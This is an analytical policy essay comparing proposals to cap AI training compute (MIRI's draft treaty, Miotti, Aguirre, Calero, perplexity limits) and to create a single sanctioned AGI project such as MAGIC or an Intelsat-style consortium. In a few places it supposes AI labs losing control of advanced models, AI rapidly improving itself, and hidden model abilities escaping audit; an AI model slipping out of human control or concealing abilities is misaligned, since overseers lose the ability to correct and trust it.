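The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend, though a well-funded university laboratory might have that many. Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the limit to eight, but they expect clusters of fewer than a hundred chips to be hard to detect already.

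A stricter cap would limit how many chips exist, or what they can do. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council restrict the number of AI chips made each year. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest building limits into the chips. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. The hardware would enforce the limit without waiting for an inspector, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready to deploy.

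### An earlier treaty and a looser cap

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban the same amount of training as the draft through a much simpler system. Developers above 10²¹ FLOP would have to follow safety and security rules, and a moratorium would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP. (Scholefield and colleagues list the treaty under the lower figure, where only regulation begins.) Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as methods improved.

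Miotti's treaty is stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it forbids possessing or using a system above the moratorium line as well as building one, with no exception for older models. It would have covered OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already released and about twenty times over the line. But its enforcement is much weaker. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware, and would negotiate later over outside investigators and an agency to verify compliance. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which, read literally, leaves out the 16-bit operations common in training. Most of what MIRI's team added two years later, including the chip limit, the resident inspectors and the approved list of methods, is meant to make a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP enforceable.

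Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would set the cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than anyone had used for a model at the time. Developers may reach that cap soon, because Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, training compute doubles about every five months, and Grok 4 already used half of what the cap would allow.

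The higher cap makes the chip rules much easier to apply. Aguirre would require close control only of clusters that can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about a thousand H100s. A cluster just below that size, running nonstop at full speed, would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors could ignore clusters sixty times larger than the ones MIRI's team wants to find. But the higher cap would also allow far more powerful models. Aguirre intends it to prevent superintelligence, and concedes that a limit this blunt probably won't stop an AGI capable of serious social disruption. He would leave that danger to liability law and licensing.

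Aguirre also wants to limit inference, which means running a trained model. No AI system could use more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The limit would apply to a whole system of connected models, so a developer couldn't escape it by dividing the work among many copies. MIRI's draft has no such limit. Scher and colleagues argue that the world must stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because controlling inference would take more invasive measures.

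In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a model's total includes the computing used to fine-tune it, prepare its data, and train any other model it learned from. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with another 3 × 10²⁶. Each run is below the cap, but the smaller model's total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ is above it. Whoever controls the hardware would report the computing to a national agency, and later to an international one as well. Eventually the chips would report it themselves, and they would need regular permission to keep working.

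### A limit on all research computing

Under Aguirre's rules, the computing used in a run that people examine and discard doesn't count towards the model they keep. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would count failed runs too, because the aim is to slow research as a whole. According to an estimate for one laboratory in one year, final training runs use only about a tenth of research computing. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which developers use to find better methods.

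Calero proposes a yearly limit on each company's research computing but gives no figure. For scale, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Half of the chips it had at the end of that year, running for a year at 40% utilisation, would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for about twenty training runs the size of Grok 4's. A company could use a yearly allowance like that to train one enormous model, so Calero would also cap the size of a single run.

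Below the yearly limit, companies would pay a tax that rises with the computing they use. Small firms would pay nothing. Calero argues that a cap suits dangers that arrive suddenly once AI passes some level, such as losing control of it, and that a tax suits harms that grow gradually, giving society a chance to adapt. A tax also lets the most valuable research continue, but it slows companies less as they become willing to pay more. A company that convinced the regulator it could handle faster progress safely would get a larger allowance, which would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety.

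This kind of limit is harder to police than a limit on training runs, because a large training run is one job on many chips, while research is thousands of smaller jobs, some of them hard to classify. Calero would count any computing that a company controls and whose results help its research, including the production of artificial training data. The regulator would start from the company's own records, then check them by subtracting the computing used for inference from the company's total computing power. A company could still cheat by labelling experiments as inference or by moving them to a subsidiary.

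A limit on each company also poses a difficulty for anyone who wants to end a race. Calero notes that it holds back only the leaders, so the followers catch up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that is when a leader cuts its precautions. The cap on single runs would then matter more, since it limits what a leader could gain from one last sprint.

### Measuring abilities instead

All of these proposals use compute as a stand-in for danger, but developers can also make a model more capable through better methods, post-training, or more computing time for each answer. A capability threshold avoids this problem by restricting dangerous abilities directly. If the worry is that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the rule can restrict that ability and allow models without it to be any size.

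Someone then has to measure the ability. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can alter the result, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability or every way of using it. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. A developer that wants to continue also has little reason to look hard for abilities that would require it to stop.

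Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince a government to step in, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs with AI could make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. A doubtful result would stop development under their rule, but not under one that requires proof of danger.

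Timing is the more serious weakness of a cap on abilities. A developer can estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it begins, but can't know what the model will be able to do until it has been trained. By then a dangerous model already exists. Somebody could steal it, and the company that paid for it will want to use it. MIRI's team would prefer to limit abilities directly, but chose to limit FLOP for this reason. Testing checkpoints during a run reduces the problem, but it can miss an ability that appears between two tests or that developers add later.

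Several of the proposals therefore use both measures. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep a compute limit as the trigger and use broad ability tests to adjust it. If a new model reached the same scores as an earlier one with half the compute, the regulator would have grounds to lower the limit. The tests would only have to track general progress, so evaluators wouldn't need to predict each danger. MIRI's draft lets its agency test new models for the same purpose.

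Aguirre combines the two differently, sorting AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before training a system that is strong in two of these, a developer would register it. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would first have to approve the developer's safety plan. Any system above the compute caps would be banned, whatever its abilities. The problem with the lower tiers is that developers would have to predict a system's abilities to know which rules applied to its training.

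### A ceiling that rises

The last choice is whether the limit should stay fixed or rise, as it would under Plan A. Calero gives the fullest argument for a rising limit. Safety researchers learn most from models that are close to being dangerous, so if a halt comes too early, they can do little with the extra time. A six-month pause at that stage only postpones the period when they can learn most, whereas a limit that rises slowly could lengthen it.

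If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it becomes 125 times larger in three years. If a cap let it only double each year, the same increase would take about seven years. Abilities would rise faster than the compute figures suggest, because methods would also improve. To control abilities directly, a regulator would need a reliable way to measure them.

Someone also has to decide how fast the limit should rise. Calero considers a schedule fixed in advance that officials could override, and automatic slowdowns that start when some measure of progress passes a set level. Either could react faster than a committee. But both depend on warning signs, and Calero accepts that a complete halt may be better if there aren't any, or if the danger appears all at once. MIRI's team disagrees with Calero most on this point. It doesn't believe anyone can tell how close the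 danger is, so it would set the limit well below today's models and keep it there until researchers have shown over several years that they can solve alignment problems.

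## Can a cap hold while methods keep improving?

MIRI would keep its limit on compute in place for years, and AI could keep improving under it. The strongest objection to any compute cap is that it shifts competition to other ways of improving AI. Developers can look for methods that get more out of each operation, train on the answers of stronger models, use more compute each time someone runs a model, or hand the research to AI systems that do it faster. If these approaches improve AI enough, someone will build the system the cap was meant to prevent without exceeding the cap.

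### How fast a fixed limit wears away

Better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Suppose the requirement halves every h months. After t months, a developer with an allowance of C operations can build what would have taken

C × 2^(t/h)

at the start. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the requirement falls about threefold a year, which makes h a little under eight months. Take h = 8 and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Four years contain six halvings, so a legal run would then match one of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. That is three times GPT-4's training compute, under a limit of about a twentieth of it.

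The true rate could be well above or below that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer model designs by 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the compute needed fell 44-fold in six years, halving every 13 months.

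| Rate of progress | Halving time | What a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP permits after four years | Time until it permits the equivalent of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, from Patel and Han | 13.2 months | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10 years |
| The 2024 estimate, rounded | 8 months | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 6 years |
| Tenfold a year, from Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 10²⁸ | 2.7 years |

Under a cap, developers would take a decade to get back to the 2025 frontier at the slowest of these rates, and less than four years at the fastest.

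Progress also lets more people reach the ceiling. With h = 8, an ability that takes a $100 million training run today would take a $1.6 million run in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Calero warns that enforcement could become infeasible once rival countries and small groups can afford to exceed the limit, and that the temptation to do so grows with the reward.

### What the newest figures show

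In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

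h should not be divided by seven, because the trend in loss reflects greater use of compute as well as better methods. The earlier rate was also unusually slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and followed with several larger runs. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. Assuming the fast stretch lasted six to nine months, that average is 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about double the old rate. The figures are good evidence that progress has sped up, but they don't give a new value for h.

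*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company with far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the best pretrained models with public weights, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $500,000 and used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3, well below 10²⁴ FLOP. A run ten times larger, close to that figure, predicted text better than any pretrained model with public weights. These comparisons cover only pretraining, but they suggest that a good part of the safety margin in MIRI's proposed compute cap disappeared within a year of the proposal.

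Progress might not continue at these rates under a cap, because most of the estimates come from years in which training runs were growing, and some methods help much more in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A company that adopts the design and then scales up would measure the fourfold gain, which a company limited to small runs would not get.

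Davidson thinks the bias is modest, because companies probably compare models trained so close together that compute has not grown much in between. In another of his invented examples, a measured gain of threefold a year drops to 2.5-fold when compute stays fixed. That lengthens the halving time from 7.6 months to 9.1, and cuts the gain over four years from 81-fold to 39-fold.

But Davidson's correction applies when compute stops growing, and a cap at 10²⁴ would cut the largest runs to a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. Calero points out that models of GPT-2's size could not have learned to reason usefully with any amount of research, and that developers need frontier-sized runs to test new kinds of training. A low cap would probably slow the discovery of methods more than Davidson's example implies, and the slow rate that Patel and Han found in very small models fits that view. The best evidence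 against that view is Magic's result. The company says it pursued efficiency because it did not have 100,000 chips, and a cap would give every developer a similar reason to do so.

### Where the effort goes instead

OpenAI's stall in pretraining resembles an accidental trial of a cap on pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all its progress up to late 2025 came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model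 practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore leave developers a very productive way to improve their models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. This is a good reason to count post-training towards a cap, as MIRI's draft does.

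A cap that counted all training would still miss the computing done when a model is used. A reasoning model can give a better answer without any change to its weights if it has longer to work, so a model that met every rule during training can become more capable as its users buy more chips. Aguirre's limit on inference is meant to address this, but it applies only to very large systems.

Distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one, lets a developer gain much of an ability without repeating the research and computation that first produced it. It mainly helps followers catch up, so a cap that holds back the leaders also limits what followers can gain this way. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms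 to steal. But if the cap is far below today's frontier, developers can still distil from the stronger models that already exist for as long as people may run them.

AI systems that do AI research are the most serious threat to a cap, because they could shorten h. Davidson describes when this would happen using a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does the research, better algorithms also mean more or better researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If r is below 1, the researchers improve too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress slows.

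Suppose h starts at eight months and each halving takes 20% less time than the one before. The 64-fold gain then arrives after 30 months instead of 48. The formula would fit infinitely many halvings before month 40, so in practice something outside it would have to stop them. If each halving instead took 20% longer than the last, the same gain would take 79 months. Nobody outside the companies can say which case is closer, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the measurements that would help settle it.

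### Battleships and cruisers

Navies faced the same problem a century ago. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, halted most battleship construction for ten years, and capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a navy could build.

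The treaty stopped the race in battleships. Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped or cancelled dozens of them, and none of the three laid down a new one from 1923 to 1936. They competed in cruisers instead. Most designers used the full 10,000 tons allowed, so the maximum became the normal size for a large cruiser. A conference at Geneva in 1927 broke down because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. By 1930 Japan had built or begun twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns.

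The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits. Designers then looked for ways to build more powerful ships within the new categories. Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre allowed on a light cruiser, and the navy later replaced them with 8-inch guns.

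The naval treaty system collapsed more over status than over loopholes. Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits on it ended at the close of 1936. But the 1930 treaty, which closed the loophole, had made the quarrel worse by restricting the ships in which Japan had been gaining ground. The anger this caused in Tokyo strengthened the officers who wanted to leave.

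Even with a large gap in its coverage, the cap on battleships prevented the most expensive part of an arms race for about fourteen years. That is encouraging for a compute cap, but AI is harder to limit than warships for two reasons. First, a navy could not get the equivalent of a battleship by building more cruisers, but a developer with better methods can stay within a FLOP limit and still produce the kind of model it was meant to prevent. Second, the diplomats of 1930 could extend their limits by counting more kinds of ship, while extending a compute cap to methods requires inspectors to look inside research.

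### Making the cap keep up

The simplest response is to lower the cap as methods improve. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, a cap that starts at C must shrink to C × 2^(−t/h) after t months, where h is the number of months it takes for the compute needed to halve. If h = 8, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 1.6 × 10²² after four years. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to a quarter of one, which is roughly the computing power of one or two home computers.

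The regulator would also need to know h. If it assumed h was eight months but the requirement fell tenfold a year, after four years the shrinking cap would permit 156 times as much effective compute as it did at the start. If h were actually 13 months, the cap would by then be about five times stricter than it needed to be, and companies would have some grounds to complain.

A limit on the result of pretraining would adjust automatically as methods improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as a shared measure for pacing. A loss limit covers gains in prediction from better methods as well as from more chips, so the halving formula no longer applies. Loss also falls gradually during a run, so a developer could stop when it reached the limit. This avoids part of the difficulty with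 capability tests, which can reveal a dangerous ability only after the model has it.

Loss is an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Lorica reports that the company worries a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and give them time to find better training methods. Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, so their loss per piece looks lower. This problem seems fixable, since Magic already measures loss per byte of text to remove such differences.

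Cheating is harder to fix, because a developer could make a model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues conclude that auditors would have to read the training algorithms and data sets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Inspectors who count chips don't need that access. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a first standard that developers could improve, but would much prefer to combine it with limits on research. Otherwise companies would build up unused methods that a rival could steal or a defector could use at once.

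Limits on research compute are meant to slow the discovery of new methods. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing from research that improves capabilities to safety work and customers. In their example, the share of a company's computing used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

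Enforcing such a cap requires knowing what each workload is for, and counting chips doesn't show this. Companies would log every workload with its owner, code and data, separate capabilities research from everything else, and let an outside auditor check the result. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research inputs needs such records, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Dean and Larsen, in a longer version of the proposal, say strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company allowed 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than its limit. Calero adds that capping each company might not be enough, since companies also learn from published work and from each other. The regulator might then need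 a limit for the whole field.

The last reply is to ban some of the research. MIRI argues that FLOP tracks ability reasonably well, especially when algorithmic progress is restricted, as it would be under MIRI's draft. Inspectors would enforce the ban in monitored runs using the approved list of methods. For runs below the monitored level, MIRI is betting that illicit research won't make 10²² FLOP enough for superintelligence.

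A ban on research into better methods would have to cover work on data as well as algorithms. In the experiments by Patel and Han, about two-thirds of the progress, counted in halvings, came from better data. A ban on new algorithms that left companies free to collect and filter text would miss most of that progress, but collecting and filtering text is ordinary work for search companies, publishers and universities. Much of the research also needs little compute. The largest runs in that study used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could finish in about seven hours. Inspectors can't find experiments of that size by looking for data centres, so they would have to rely on what researchers publish, where they work and what colleagues report. Calero doubts that governments would accept the political consequences of telling companies and academics what they may study. MIRI expects such a ban to be even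 harder to verify if software that can do the work of capable AI researchers becomes widely available.

### Does a monopoly avoid the problem?

A sanctioned monopoly has no rivals, so there is no race within the project for a cap to shift toward better methods, and the project can decide for itself when to use them. If the project has its own cap, as Bilge's laboratory would, better methods still weaken that cap as they would any other, although the people best placed to notice would have less reason to exploit it.

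Even with one sanctioned project, everyone else is still under a compute cap. Bilge's treaty would let the laboratory use 250 times as much training compute as outsiders. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months (h = 8), outsiders could lawfully match what the laboratory's original limit allowed in a little over five years. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, they could do so in about two and a half. The laboratory might still be ahead, because its methods would have improved too, but its lead wouldn't make the outsiders' models less dangerous.

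Exempting one project from the cap could speed this up. The project would develop stronger models and better methods than anyone would have under a shared cap, which would give outsiders more to steal and, if it sold access, more to distil from. But a monopoly could also hire many of the people who would otherwise improve methods elsewhere, and investors would have less reason to fund the remaining researchers if they couldn't back frontier work. That might lengthen h outside the project, but only where the project kept its methods secret and the ban on rivals applied. Governments that wanted to keep outsiders below a fixed level of ability would still have to lower the outside limit, audit research computing or restrict what people may study.

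## How would a single sanctioned project work, and would it end the race?

Better methods would weaken a monopoly's limits on outside developers just as they would weaken a shared cap, so the case for a monopoly has to rest on how the exempt project would use its freedom. Supporters expect a developer without rivals to be careful. That depends on whether it really has no rivals and on what its founders set it up to do.

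### MAGIC: one laboratory for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP as the threshold above which only MAGIC, their proposed international consortium, could train models. MIRI later chose the same threshold for its proposed ban. The United States and China might found the consortium with a few supporters, but they would have to promise early on that any state could join. Members would block large training runs at home and refuse to sell AI chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

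Members would at first share scientific results from narrow systems, perhaps new medical treatments. They might later share income from general-purpose systems, if the consortium judged any of them safe. A state that stayed out would get only a lower risk of catastrophe. Companies everywhere could keep building narrow tools, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud.

MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, among the largest in 2023, and try to match their abilities with designs they could prove safe. If that worked, they would move slowly to more capable models; otherwise, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. The laboratory would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would face prison for leaking secrets.

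*Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, explains that a global compute cap on everyone else would make such patience possible, because MAGIC could do its research without getting drawn into a race. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to that cap.

### Intelsat for AGI: a club that others can buy into

Forethought proposes a much smaller founding group for its Intelsat-style project. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan's factories are at least as important to that supply, but Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Other governments could buy shares later, as could companies worth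 more than a trillion dollars, though companies would have no vote.

The project would own the models but hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. Members would promise to end their own frontier training, but the draft treaty attached to the note would restrict only training above 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute of Grok 4. A member could exceed that limit with the project's approval, as long as overseers could verify that the new model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Companies could also keep racing each other up to the limit.

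Countries outside the project would get more than under MAGIC. A country would be "in good standing" if it trained no models above the line without permission and launched no cyberattacks on members. It would get AI trade, access to the models, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought sets aside a tenth of the equity for such countries, half divided equally and half by population.

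If every country outside the founding group accepted, China's share would be about 1%. That is a small payment for giving up frontier AI development, so China's main reasons to accept would have to be the promise about sovereignty and the threat of losing AI trade. The benefits for outsiders don't include frontier chips, which members could buy. China could do better by joining and buying some of the 23% of equity on sale to later members.

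### A national project on the Manhattan model

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and its name is now shorthand for a national effort to reach AGI. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. Congress would fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give orders for AI equipment the highest priority rating, so that suppliers filled them first. Because the recommendation doesn't ban other developers, it would subsidise a race rather than create a monopoly.

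Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how a president might get a monopoly without a formal ban. The Defense Production Act lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government directed enough chips to its own project, nobody else in the country could train a frontier model. Whether the Act permits this is open to dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

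Under a single sanctioned project, American companies would have to work for the project or stop developing frontier AI. The commission's plan offers other countries nothing in return for staying out of the race. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for an outcome that lets adversaries keep their sovereignty, but accepts that this may be impossible.

Public ownership doesn't by itself create a monopoly, and neither does including foreign partners. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs, but a government could own several laboratories and let them compete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint frontier project for a group of "bridge powers" that want to protect their own sovereignty and security. Unless these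 countries could stop other developers, their project would add another competitor to the race. Under *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the allied partnership would gradually become a monopoly if it succeeded, absorbing private and national rivals until the number of frontier projects fell from perhaps four to perhaps one.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | National project |
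|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Any state that signs | Nine founders, then states and large companies that invest | One government and its contractors |
| Who must stay below the line | Everyone else in the world | Members without the project's approval, and outsiders that want its benefits | Domestic companies, if the government bans them or takes the chips |
| What other countries get for staying out | Nothing beyond a safer world | Some profits, model access, AI trade and a promise about sovereignty | Nothing, in the commission's plan |
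| What the project does first | Tries to make existing abilities safe | Trains models larger than anyone else's | Tries to reach AGI before other countries |

### Why one developer might be safer

A developer with no close rival loses little by stopping, so it has time to test its models and wait for better safety methods. Security staff have one project to protect instead of five or six. If something goes wrong, a single authority can order a halt without persuading competitors to do the same.

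The argument depends most on the project having no close rival, and only MAGIC aims for that worldwide. Intelsat for AGI and a national project could end the race only among the developers they control, and they would have to try to stay ahead of everyone else.

### Competition inside the project, and from China

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would change if the United States merged its AGI developers or shut down all but one. They expect less racing among Western companies, though perhaps not much less, because teams inside the project could race each other. Governments have sometimes encouraged such competition, as when the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. If Intelsat for AGI hired several companies, they would compete for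 its next contract.

A merger would also end some useful competition. Companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have reason to make safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer. Hadshar and Davidson add that the alternative to a merger needn't be today's race, since regulation could restrain several separate companies. Either arrangement would work well only if the government did its job well, and a government that couldn't regulate five companies competently is unlikely to run one giant project competently.

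The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. China might respond to an American merger by centralising its own developers, speeding up, or trying harder to steal American models. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could slow the project too. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear but tentatively guess that the race would intensify.

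In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking a race. If they are right, an American project launched to beat China could push China into racing. MAGIC avoids this problem if China is a founder, but Intelsat for AGI avoids it only if China accepts a junior role in a US-led project.

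### How much time does a larger lead buy?

The best reply is that a big enough lead makes China's reaction less important. Hadshar and Davidson point out that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a country far ahead can slow down later. Forethought's Intelsat plan relies on this. Its larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, and the note accepts that drawback in exchange for the ability to stop and start.

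We can estimate how much time this might gain. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and better methods triple what each operation achieves over the same period. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. A rival whose effective compute grows at that rate would make up a threefold difference in log 3 ÷ log 15 of a year, or about five months, and a tenfold difference in about ten months.

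Merging the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates would have given the project about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.6 times what OpenAI had. A merger could therefore achieve roughly a threefold increase with existing chips, if it also took the ones that serve customers. A tenfold increase would need many new data centres.

Now suppose that separate American companies would reach some dangerous level of ability in month 24.

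| What happens | US reaches the level | China reaches it | Longest pause before China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| US merges, with runs 3 times larger | Month 19 | Month 31 | 12 months |
| US merges, with runs 10 times larger | Month 14 | Month 31 | 17 months |
| Both countries merge, both with runs 3 times larger | Month 19 | Month 26 | 7 months |
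| US merges, with runs 3 times larger, and China steals the model a month later | Month 19 | Month 20 | 1 month |

If China doesn't react, it reaches the dangerous level in month 31 whether or not the Americans merge. The merger gives the American project five or ten more months to study dangerous models before anyone else has them. That could help a lot if Calero is right that safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous level. But those models would also exist five or ten months sooner, and somebody could steal them or lose control of them.

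If China matches the merger, the United States has the same seven-month lead as before and everyone has five fewer months to prepare. The reply therefore works only if China can't keep up. Hadshar and Davidson accept that it might not be able to, because it may not have enough computing power.

A leader also has to know how big its lead is before it can use it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A project that believed its lead was twelve months, but feared it might be three, would probably not pause for ten.

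Even a year may be too little, as it was for the three laboratories in Gan's model. But Forethought thinks pauses of a few months at the right moments could be hugely valuable. The two views are compatible if safety researchers already know what to do and only need time. If they still lack the basic ideas, a few months won't help much. A worldwide monopoly could wait as long as its members could keep everyone else below the limit.

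### One place to guard

A single project would have fewer systems for thieves to attack and more money to protect them. It would probably also get the government's best security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights.

That is a good argument for government help, but less clearly one for a merger. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves to the same standard. A single project would also attract more determined attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies would. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from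 China. That would still be valuable if the worry is terrorists, but it wouldn't protect the lead the project depends on.

Security also makes the research harder to check. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers in member countries. This precaution is sound, because someone else might use a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model to make the largest models much more powerful. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed laboratory. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be less secure and harder to control than a single site.

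Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. A monopoly needs outside checking more than competing companies do, because it has no competitors with the skill and motive to find its mistakes.

### One decision to stop

A single authority can stop the project quickly, but only if bad news reaches it and it is willing to act. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system in which technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute rose by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of warning signs. The factor matters when runs grow as fast as they would under the Intelsat plan. In a tenfold scale-up, reporting at every doubling would produce three reports, while reporting at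 every sixfold increase, the interval Google DeepMind has used for its own tests, would produce one.

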